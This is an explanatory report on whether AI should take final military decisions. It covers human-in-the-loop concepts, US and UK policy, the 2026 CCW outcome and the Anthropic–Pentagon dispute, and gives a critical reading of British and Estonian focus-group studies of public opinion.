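# Should military AI ever make the final decision? What the public and practitioners think, and how to judge the evidence

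## What a final military decision is, and who has to take it today

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in aerial images, ranking possible targets or proposing plans to a commander. Much of it only advises people, but some weapons can pick out a target and attack it without further approval once a person has switched them on. Governments, soldiers, companies and citizens disagree about whether a machine should ever make the final decision in a military action, above all the decision to kill. Researchers have put the question to the public and to practitioners, meaning people who serve in, train for or work with armed forces and may have to use such systems. Their answers are hard to interpret without knowing which decision they had in mind and what role they thought the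 human had in it.

### One strike, step by step

The final decision is the step after which a military action goes ahead unless someone stops it. For example, a brigade might be looking for a rocket launcher that has been firing on a town.

Drones, satellites and radio receivers first collect far more images and signals than analysts can look through. At this stage, AI can scan the images and mark whatever resembles a launcher. In this case it marks a truck under netting at the edge of a village.

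The next step is target nomination, in which an analyst or a program puts the truck on a list of candidate targets, with its position and the grounds for suspicion. Software can check the sighting against other sources. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine lists this as a use of AI, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. Targeting experts in the story hoped for automatic checks against public maps, which could flag an anomaly for a human to review.

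The third step is to recommend either waiting or striking and, for a strike, to specify the weapon, direction, hour and expected harm to people nearby. A decision-support system is a program that analyses information or recommends options but leaves a human free to accept or reject them.

Then a commander approves or refuses the strike. Recognising the truck as a launcher is not enough to justify a strike, because the law of war requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out. If a clinic stands forty metres from the truck, someone has to weigh the benefit of destroying the launcher against the danger to the patients.

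The last step is release, when a crew fires the weapon. The crew can still abort, but the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, so the final decision in this case was the commander's approval. If the commander had instead given the crew standing permission to attack any launcher they could confirm, approval and release would have been one act, and the final decision would have been the crew's.

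Even when a person makes the final decision, AI can shape the result at every earlier step. If the software fails to mark a clinic, the commander decides with false information. Procedure determines who makes the final decision, but how much that person's judgement changes the outcome is a separate empirical question.

### Degrees of human involvement

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a human approves. In the launcher case, the software may find the truck, nominate it as a target and recommend a missile, but no missile launches until the commander agrees.

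With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The same software would prepare the missile and launch it after, say, thirty seconds unless an operator intervened, so doing nothing would count as consent. The machine takes the final decision, and the value of the operator's veto depends on how much the operator can see and learn in that time.

Full autonomy also removes the veto. The commander sends an armed drone to circle over a district for six hours and attack any vehicle that matches a stored description of the launcher. The drone is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A person still decided to activate it but, as A News points out, may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since a remotely piloted one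 may leave every decision about targets to its operator. Some autonomous weapons also use no AI.

Who makes the final decision can change during a single flight. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. A survey question that describes such a drone as "controlled by a human" may therefore be accurate for only part of its flight.

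Many critics of autonomous weapons ask for something stricter than a human in the loop. They want meaningful human control, which requires a person who understands the system, can intervene in time and can be held responsible. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour but cannot check any of them is in the loop without having meaningful control. An operator on the loop may have it if they know the system well and have ten minutes to stop it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants states to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people.

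Most of the debate is about strikes, but other military decisions can kill as many people. Some are about escalation. After a shooting at a border, a government has to choose between a protest, a limited reprisal and a larger attack, and software might forecast how the other side would respond to each. In nuclear warning, officers have minutes to judge whether an alarm was caused by real missiles or a fault, and a leader relies largely on that judgement when deciding whether to retaliate. When a town has to be evacuated before an advance, someone has to choose the road. A program could compare the routes by traffic, damage and exposure to fire, and a bad choice would kill people even though nobody on that side had fired a shot. Rules on autonomous weapons do not cover these decisions, because none of them involves a weapon selecting a target. A person who rejects AI approval of strikes might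 not reject an AI choice of evacuation route.

### What the rules require now

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, and beyond that each state sets its own policy.

In the United States the main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption, according to the department's announcement of the 2023 version.

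The quoted phrase does not require a human to approve each attack, and the word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgement to be settled case by case. Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported. American policy therefore regulates how the Pentagon approves weapons that take the final decision themselves, but does not ban them.

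The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, is also mainly about weapons. Its scope clause names autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it. A program that only ranks targets for a commander does not fire a weapon, so it does not fit easily within the directive's scope.

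On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The memorandum also told the department to adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September, but no updated directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 version is the last one known.

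The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, a separate document on how US forces decide what to fire at, has changed faster. Officials approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's reporters, who read it, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a chapter about the future and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a command devoted to autonomous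 and robotic systems, though MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* puts its creation about a year away.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, uses a similar phrase, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement" in decisions about targets. *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought them out of date. The site is a weak source on British policy, but better-placed outlets reported signs of the same rethinking. At the start of June Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about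 having a human in the loop". Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told a drone conference in Riga that human supervision should be normal but that Britain also needed to be able to remove it in certain circumstances. Yet the British government had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans to develop any.

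Those reports show that officials were discussing a change, but not that Britain has made one. A new government has since taken office, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) observes that it has increased its commitment to military AI. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026), director of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the government's plans for autonomous targeting, raising concerns about human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. In late November the defence minister Luke Pollard nevertheless repeated the older formula in an answer to Parliament. According to the summary in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, he said that human involvement must be "context-appropriate" and that humans must remain responsible and accountable for the use of force. This formula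 probably never required a human to choose every target, since a minister could permit a good deal of autonomy and still claim to honour it.

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. Around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and a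 single objection can block a measure because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The conference's president and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed at the UN General Assembly in October. Both verdicts are fair, because the states have agreed to draft something after more than ten years of discussion, but the convention will probably contain no rule about who must take the final decision until at least 2028.

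### The Iran war and the dispute with Anthropic

US forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, supplied tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in its Iran operations, NDTV reports. NOTUS lists Iran and Venezuela among the large operations in which the Pentagon has deployed AI-powered systems. Neither account shows what the software contributed to any particular strike.

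That gap matters most in the case of Minab, an Iranian city where a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's account does not connect AI with the choice of target, so it does not support citing Minab as an example of machine error. Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon call for similar care. AP notes that Israel used American technology to track targets and that the number of civilians killed rose sharply, which fuelled fears that the tools had contributed, but the two facts together do not show that they did.

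A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This does not contradict the new doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the relevant chapter deals with the future. But the statement is the department's own account of its conduct, and the word "critical" leaves open whether a human is always in the loop for other decisions.

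Outside checks are rare. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes one, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials building ten AI projects, some of which were meant to identify targets automatically. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The answers also concern development and monitoring, so they are not evidence for or against the assurance that a human approves each strike.

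The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought the question of who should make the final decision into court, at least indirectly. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Improvements in the technology could change the position on reliability without necessarily changing the position on human decisions.

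When negotiations failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect government systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. He announced this in late February and issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

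So far the courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic over the wider restrictions. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as reported in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through how it trained the model, so the department had grounds to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law with threats such as foreign sabotage in mind, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds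 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic and the government agree on which uses the company refused, but Anthropic alleges unlawful retaliation, while the government says it acted for national security. The appeals court ruled on procurement and constitutional law and did not decide whether a machine may make the final decision to strike. The case does bear on who sets the limits. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to write contracts so that no company can block the use of an AI system it has supplied, which would leave those limits to the government's own rules.

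### Ways of learning what people think

Several of the arguments above rest on claims about opinion. Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable", and researchers can check whether citizens agree. Semafor printed its report on the British officials beside a chart of public views in five countries. Researchers have four main ways of studying such opinions, and the rocket launcher example can show how they differ.

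A focus group is a moderated discussion among a few people. Researchers use it to learn how people reason, not to measure how many hold a view. Eight participants might talk for an hour about whether software should approve the strike on the truck, while the moderator listens for what worries them and what changes their minds.

Pollsters ask everyone in a larger sample the same fixed questions. They choose the sample to resemble a population so that they can estimate what share of that population would approve.

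In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question or scenario. Half might read that the software makes fewer mistakes than a human commander, and the other half that it makes more. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance comes from that detail.

In a behavioural test, people perform the task. For example, a cadet at a simulator receives recommendations to strike a truck, some of them wrong, and the researchers record whether the cadet checks each one, overrules it or simply approves it.

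## Asking people in groups: the British and Estonian discussions

Focus groups on military AI are rare. In two published studies, one British and one Estonian, members of the public discussed it at length, including who should make the final decision. Participants in both countries mostly wanted a human to make life-and-death decisions. Both studies contain slips in arithmetic and wording that affect what readers can conclude from them.

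### Four online groups in Britain

Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, report on four discussions they held over Microsoft Teams between 16 and 25 May 2022. Most of the team were psychologists at Nottingham Trent University. The team wrote to research volunteers in three databases kept by the university's psychology department and advertised on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. They stopped recruiting once each group had reached a minimum size. Participants needed internet access and received a £10 voucher.

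The researchers grouped people by age because they expected them to talk more freely with others like themselves. The four groups had seven people aged 18 to 30, five aged 31 to 40, six aged 51 to 60, and only three over 60. Sessions lasted between 50 and 64 minutes. Even if the group of seven had the longest session and the two researchers present said nothing, each person would have had about nine minutes to speak.

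Those group sizes add up to 21, although the abstract gives 20 participants. The groups are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, and nobody was aged 41 to 50, so the team probably planned a third group for that age band and then did not hold it or left it out, though they do not explain the gap. A difference of one participant changes no finding, but readers who see "aged between 18 and 70" in the abstract would not know that an age band is missing.

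The moderators first asked participants what they knew about AI and how they used it. They then asked what AI in defence might be, whether participants would trust it and when its use would be acceptable. Hadlington and colleagues don't mention showing participants a film, scenario or picture of a weapon, so participants seem to have supplied their own examples.

The team studied the transcripts using thematic analysis, a method of finding repeated patterns of meaning in what people say. An analyst reads the transcripts several times, labels passages with short codes, groups related codes into possible themes, checks those themes against the transcripts, and then names and defines them. For example, one participant asked who would answer for an AI-directed attack on a compound that turned out to be a school. An analyst might code that passage "who is to blame", group it with similar passages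 under accountability, and place accountability within a wider theme about the role of humans.

The British team worked inductively, drawing the themes from the transcripts instead of starting with a list. One researcher led the coding, a second added to it, and two more reviewed the result. The team do not report having two people code the same transcript separately and compare their labels, so the four themes and eleven sub-themes depend a good deal on one researcher's judgement. That is common in this kind of research, and the team acknowledge the risk of subjectivity.

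The Ministry of Defence was involved in the study. Nottingham Trent University's project page, *Public perceptions of AI use in military contexts*, gives the commission's value as £91,000 and lists two internal reports to the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Sarah Knight, a co-author of the study, works at that laboratory. The ministry's research ethics committee approved the study, and outsiders need the laboratory's permission to see the data.

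There is no sign that the ministry's sponsorship led anyone to misreport the participants, and a ministry hoping for public approval of autonomous weapons would not have wanted the main finding. The sponsor's concerns are easier to see in the framing. Hadlington and colleagues warn in their introduction that laws driven by public misconceptions could damage British defence, and they recommend better communication to allay people's fears. Better communication may help people whose fears rest on a factual mistake, but it will do little for those who understand the technology and think that a machine should not decide whom to kill.

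### "In any shape or form"

The central result is that participants were, in the researchers' summary, "generally against allowing AI to make a final decision in any shape or form" in defence. The researchers report no vote or count, so "generally" could mean twelve people or nineteen.

The remarks quoted in support describe different kinds of human involvement. Someone in the group aged 31 to 40 wanted decisions "handed off to a human or a group of people", which would put a human in the loop. A participant in their fifties was frightened by the idea of a nuclear bomb that nobody could stop once it was set. A veto would address that fear, so this person might accept a human on the loop. Another member of the same group wanted people to evaluate what decisions had been made, which could happen after a strike. In a fourth remark, a participant asked only for human involvement "somewhere along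 the line". Almost any weapon would meet that condition, because a person has to activate it.

Only the request to hand decisions to people clearly rules out a machine making the final decision. The others may have meant the same thing, but the printed extracts include no follow-up question that would settle it. A moderator could have asked whether giving an officer thirty seconds to cancel the launch would be enough.

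One participant may have described an exception, imagining a system that detects nuclear missiles heading for Britain. This person was happy for the defence to go ahead if the warning was correct. It is not clear who would give the order to fire, but missile defence leaves very little time for human approval, and a ban on machine decisions "in any shape or form" would include decisions to fire in missile defence.

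The finding belongs to a broader theme about humans in the system. Participants tended to describe AI as a machine that does what people have told it to do, so they worried that it would inherit human faults. One said, "Whatever is created, it takes on the biases of whoever is creating it". Hadlington and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that the same groups wanted humans to supervise the machine. The two views are compatible if one person builds the system and another, with different knowledge, checks it, though such a check may not work.

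The researchers also think that participants missed the purpose of AI by insisting on fixed human limits. They cite a definition from the US Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, under which AI works without much human oversight or learns from experience. They are right about the technology, since a system that learns can behave in ways no programmer wrote down. But some participants were describing limits they thought people *should* set, and a definition of AI cannot show that they were wrong to want those limits.

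Participants repeatedly raised accountability. The participant who imagined the bombed school wondered whether to blame the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or the people in the room. Someone in the oldest group asked how responsibility could be programmed into a system at all. Participants wanted to know that somebody would answer for a mistake, but they did not agree on who.

The quotations are labelled only by group number, so a reader cannot tell whether five remarks from one group came from five people or from one. Two remarks appear twice under different headings. The researchers say that all four groups demanded human input, but the quotations under that heading come from only three. The claim may well be right, because a member of the missing group, the oldest, says in the passage on errors that leaving the machine to make up its own mind would lead to trouble.

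### Acceptable uses, trust and sources of information

The British groups mentioned data processing, dull routine work, bomb disposal, scouting and early warning as acceptable uses. They objected to critical decisions made without any human involvement. One participant drew a "red line" at AI that treats people as collateral.

Hadlington and colleagues conclude that participants accepted non-lethal uses and rejected lethal ones. The extracts fit another explanation about as well, that participants objected more to the lack of human control than to lethal force. Most of the examples they approved of were non-lethal and also left important decisions to people, while those they rejected tended to involve killing without human control. Nobody in the printed extracts discusses a case like the launcher strike, in which a commander approves the use of lethal force, as the Pentagon says commanders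 do now.

Participants distinguished between trusting the machine and trusting the organisation using it. Some found it hard to trust a computer without what one called a "personal touch". Others talked about the armed forces, which one older participant trusted "to some degree". A single question about trust in military AI would not distinguish people who trust the army but doubt its software from people who think the software is excellent but fear what the army would do with it.

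The groups linked trust in the machine to errors. One participant thought designers do not always consider every possibility. Another imagined a false alarm setting off a nuclear war. A few feared a system would "go rogue", which could mean a malfunction or something closer to rebellion.

The last theme was information. Participants said that the mass media exaggerated and had agendas, but they drew on films themselves, including *Back to the Future* and old James Bond stories. One said they did not know whether some of the technology was real or came from a television show. Another followed discussions on Reddit but found them too technical. Participants wanted clearer information but accepted that the military must keep some of it from an enemy. One suggested that the government hold an open public conference.

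Some participants suspected that the public hears about military technology only years later, or through leaks. Hadlington and colleagues see this as conspiratorial thinking, which seems harsh given how the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine came to light. The researchers report in their discussion that stories of machines enslaving or destroying humanity did not come up often, but they conclude that inaccurate narratives and conspiracy theories generally drove people's assumptions. They did not test what participants knew or trace where they had learned it, so this conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports.

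### Six groups in Estonia and a film of an armed robot

Pekarev (2023) took a more direct approach in *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* by showing people a weapon. Janar Pekarev, a major in the Estonian Defence Forces who was then a doctoral student in sociology, worked with a research group from the Estonian Military Academy. The discussions took place over Zoom in spring 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 53 participants, 25 women and 28 men, were divided into six groups of eight or nine, four speaking Estonian and two speaking Russian. Thirty-three participants had higher education.

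A market research company recruited the participants and led the sessions, according to *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral thesis that describes the method in more detail. Members of the research team could follow on Zoom without appearing on screen. The work was part of iMUGS, a European project to develop unmanned ground vehicles for armed forces, so this sponsor also had an interest in the technology.

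Each session lasted about two hours and covered twelve questions. The moderator asked first about life during the pandemic, then about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Participants then watched a short film in which an armed ground vehicle from Milrem Robotics moved through a forest and attacked a target. They gave their first reactions before discussing how much control people should keep, whether they would trust such a vehicle if it came towards them, and who should make life-and-death decisions.

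It is unclear whether participants thought they had seen an autonomous weapon or a remote-controlled gun, and they could reasonably have differed. In the thesis, Pekarev describes a machine engaging an enemy armoured vehicle "autonomously" after a human operator, visibly at a distance, had activated it. But participants were later told, in a question, that the machines in the film "are currently controlled by humans".

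Pekarev also used thematic analysis, but deductively, taking the themes from an earlier review of the scholarly literature and then looking for passages in the transcripts that fit each one. The themes were decision-making, accountability, employment (meaning use of the weapons), ethics and regulation. This approach makes it easier to compare the public's concerns with those of scholars, but harder to notice a concern that scholars have not raised. Participants still raised at least one unexpected subject, patriotism. One man argued that defence needs somebody who wants to protect the country, and others doubted that anyone could program that desire into a machine.

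Pekarev reports that more than half of the participants trusted human decisions more than machine decisions. About a third favoured machine decisions that were predictable and did not threaten human life. A 46-year-old Russian-speaking man expressed the majority view when he said that machines could be tools but not decision-makers.

Some individual answers reveal more than that division. A 24-year-old man said that machines that independently decide to end a life are immoral, without mentioning their accuracy. A 32-year-old woman said that if a machine could tell everybody apart correctly, she would no longer trust a person. Better software might change her answer about the launcher strike but probably not his. In a poll that asked only whether they trusted today's machines to choose targets, both might have said no.

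Other participants set different limits. A 28-year-old woman thought a robot could perhaps be allowed to give a dying person a life-saving injection, while a 45-year-old man would not let one decide whether to turn off a ventilator. Both are life-and-death medical decisions, but turning off a ventilator may end a life rather than save one.

Pekarev labels most quotations with the speaker's group, language, age, sex and education, so readers can follow a person from one passage to another, which they cannot do in the British study. For example, a 36-year-old woman in the first group described a choice between saving a terminally ill child and an elderly Nobel prize winner, and doubted whether a machine could weigh such details. Elsewhere she said that machines are faster and more accurate than people and that she would trust them in less drastic situations.

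### Reading the Estonian counts

Focus-group researchers often avoid numbers. Pekarev gives them, which makes the study easier to check.

| Subject | Answers | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what the machine does? | Commander 9, chief of defence 7, state 5, operator 3, software engineer 3, head of state 2 | Not given | 29 mentions |
| Who should defend your country? | Machines 22, soldiers 9, both 3 | 19 | 53 |
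| Whom would you rather have on the enemy side? | Soldiers 17, machines 16 | 20 | 53 |
| Is developing the weapons right or wrong? | Right 7, wrong 7, both 13 | 26 | 53 |
| Should their development be banned? | Ban 7, develop 13 | 26 | 46 |

The figures on responsibility count "associations", meaning mentions, and one person could have made several. Commanders and the chief of defence together received 16 of the 29 mentions. At first, participants tended to say that everyone involved was responsible, and the moderator asked about individual criminal liability. Pekarev reports that by the end of each discussion there was a consensus that the person who gave the order should answer for the result. That may be a fair description of how the discussions ended, but the table records mentions by at most 29 people, so some of the consensus must have been other participants not objecting.

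Pekarev also writes that nobody explicitly mentioned liability at the political level, which slightly contradicts the table's two mentions of the head of state. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that participants refused to accept a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

In the thesis, Pekarev adds a computer analysis of which words occurred together. "Responsible" correlated most strongly with "programmer" (0.69), followed by "order" (0.63) and "officer" (0.60). Participants often mentioned programmers to clear them of responsibility, like the 23-year-old woman who said that it was definitely not the software engineer. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the groups blamed programmers. Pekarev points out this distinction, which only the transcripts could have revealed.

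On defence, 22 participants chose machines and 9 chose soldiers, but the 22 answers cannot all be counted as support for letting a machine make the final decision. Those who chose machines usually did so to spare the lives of fellow citizens. A parent may prefer to lose a robot rather than a daughter without agreeing that the robot may choose whom to shoot. The moderator had also asked about "unmanned ground vehicles", which need not be autonomous, though Pekarev discusses the answers as a choice between troops and autonomous weapons.

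Pekarev reports that participants would prefer, by 17 to 16, to face human soldiers, because people are more predictable and might show mercy. Pekarev compares the Estonian answers with those of people at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2016, where 55% wanted an autonomous AI weapon system to defend their country and 66% would rather be invaded by human combatants. The Davos figures show a clear pattern of wanting the machines only for one's own side, but in Estonia the preference for human opponents depends on a single answer.

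The ban question has the most problems. Its answers account for only 46 of the 53 participants. The same numbers, 7, 13 and 26, also appear in the ethics row along with another 7, so perhaps somebody dropped or copied a figure by mistake. Campaigners on either side could quote the ban results, since 65% of the 20 people who took a side favoured development, but only 25% of all 53 participants did, and 62% have no recorded position.

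Here too the moderator asked about unmanned ground vehicles, but the table's heading refers to autonomous weapons. Some people who favoured development did not welcome it. One said that countries were forced to develop such things, and another compared the arms race to a ladder that it would not be sensible to step off. Pekarev explains that few people favoured a ban because they generally thought it unlikely to happen. However, someone can think a ban unlikely and still want one.

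Some Russian-speaking participants flatly opposed developing autonomous weapons. The two Russian-speaking groups had 18 people in total, far too few to describe the opinions of a minority that makes up roughly a quarter of Estonia's population. Pekarev mentions the difference but sensibly leaves demographic comparisons out of the main analysis.

The large number of missing answers has several causes. The university's ethics committee approved the study with changes, and the team reworded yes-or-no questions as open ones. The moderator told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. With nine people discussing twelve questions in two hours, each person would have had about one minute per question. The "N/A" column therefore includes people who had no opinion, people who thought the answer depended on the circumstances, and one who would have preferred the researchers to ask experts.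 If the team had wanted reliable counts, they could have had each person fill in a short questionnaire privately before and after the discussion.

### What twenty or fifty people can show

Suppose the British researchers had drawn 20 people at random from the whole population. If a share *p* of the public holds some view, the probability that none of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The researchers would therefore have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing a view held by 10% of the public, and about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing one held by 5%.

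Estonia's larger total makes it less likely that a minority view was missed. With 53 randomly chosen people, the chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 5% of the public falls to about 7%. A researcher would need 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and that person may still not voice the view.

By the same reasoning, agreement among a few participants is limited evidence of what the public thinks. Even if all 20 people in a random sample rejected machine decisions, as many as 14% of the public might still accept them, at the usual 95% confidence level. The British participants were not a random sample but people who join research databases or answer advertisements, and no formula can correct for that. The oldest group had only three members, and a random group of that size would miss a view held by a third of people over 60 about 30% of the time.

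If the Estonian participants had answered by tossing coins, 20 answers would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The answers on a ban are therefore weak evidence of any majority, even among people who took a side. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 9 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the preference for being defended by machines is harder to attribute to chance. However, both percentages assume that people answer independently. In a focus group, one person's remark that machines save soldiers' lives can influence the answers that follow.

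These limits apply to claims about how many people hold a view, but one clear example is enough to show that a view exists. The Estonian woman who would stop trusting people if machines could identify everyone correctly shows that some resistance depends on accuracy, and a pollster can then write a question to measure how common this is. The British remarks about human involvement "somewhere along the line" also help pollsters, because they show that respondents may agree to the words "human control" while picturing very different arrangements.

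Group discussions can also show whether people's opinions change when someone challenges them. In Estonia, participants first said "everyone" was responsible, then later named the person giving the order. A poll that recorded only the first answer would have missed this change. But the later answer may not be people's real opinion, because the moderator's questions helped produce it.

### Showing a weapon or asking about "defence"

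When the British researchers asked about AI in defence, participants talked about data analysis, bomb disposal, early warning, James Bond and nuclear war. The Estonian participants had just watched an armed vehicle in a forest, and they talked more about soldiers' lives, enemy machines and what such a vehicle would do if it broke through the lines.

The film probably contributed to that difference. A robot with a gun visibly replaces a soldier, so people immediately ask whose life it saves. Software that ranks targets is harder to picture, and people may think first about who wrote it. This may be partly why the British groups dwelt on programmers' biases, whereas the Estonians mostly excused programmers and held commanders responsible.

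The comparison cannot prove that the film had this effect, however. Estonia borders Russia and has a large reserve army. The British groups met three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, while the Estonian groups met a year earlier. The Estonian sessions were also twice as long and used different themes. To isolate the effect of the film, one team would have to recruit all the groups in the same way, show the film to half of them, chosen at random, and ask everyone the same questions.

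Other prompts also influenced the discussion. The Estonian moderator mentioned self-driving cars in the second question, and when the conversation reached life-and-death decisions, participants returned to traffic and to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway tram. One man argued that a car that has to choose whose life to save is not ready for the road. But road accidents differ from strikes, in which somebody intends to kill. Participants might have reasoned differently if the warm-up had been about air defence.

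Neither approach gave participants a specific final decision to consider. A moderator could do so by reading out the launcher case and stopping at each step. One version could end with a request for approval and another with a thirty-second countdown. Participants could say at which step they would insist on a person and what that person would need to know. The moderator could then change one fact, such as making the software more accurate than the officer or putting an enemy missile in the air, and ask whether anyone had changed their mind.

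### Panels held since then

The British groups met six months before ChatGPT's release and four years before the rethinking among British officials that Semafor reported. New discussions would be valuable, but no focus group or citizens' panel from 2025 or 2026 seems to have dealt with final military decisions. Such methods are uncommon in research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 6% were classed as using qualitative methods and a further 8.4% as using interviews.

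The closest recent panel concerned intelligence work. *UK public attitudes to national security data processing* combined a citizens' panel with a representative survey. Computer Weekly, which attributes the research to the British centre CETaS, reports that the panel had 33 members and the survey covered 3,554 adults. Support for letting national security agencies process data was strong, though lower among young and vulnerable adults. People did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by humans, and they cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy.

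Analysing medical records is very different from approving a missile launch, so those results cannot be applied to strikes. Pairing a panel with a large poll is still worth copying. Neither the British nor the Estonian focus groups had such a poll.

*Let's talk AI*, by Waind, Porter and Kashef, describes three workshops about AI trained on sensitive data, held in late 2025 with the same 22 people in England, who had little prior knowledge of AI or data research. The organisers report in DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026) that the conversation kept drifting towards ChatGPT and similar services, and they think media coverage was the likely reason. Group discussions of military AI would have the same problem. In 2022 participants who heard the word "AI" thought of films and drones, but today many would probably think of a chatbot. A moderator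 who asked about "AI in defence" without further explanation might mostly collect opinions about the use of chatbots in war.

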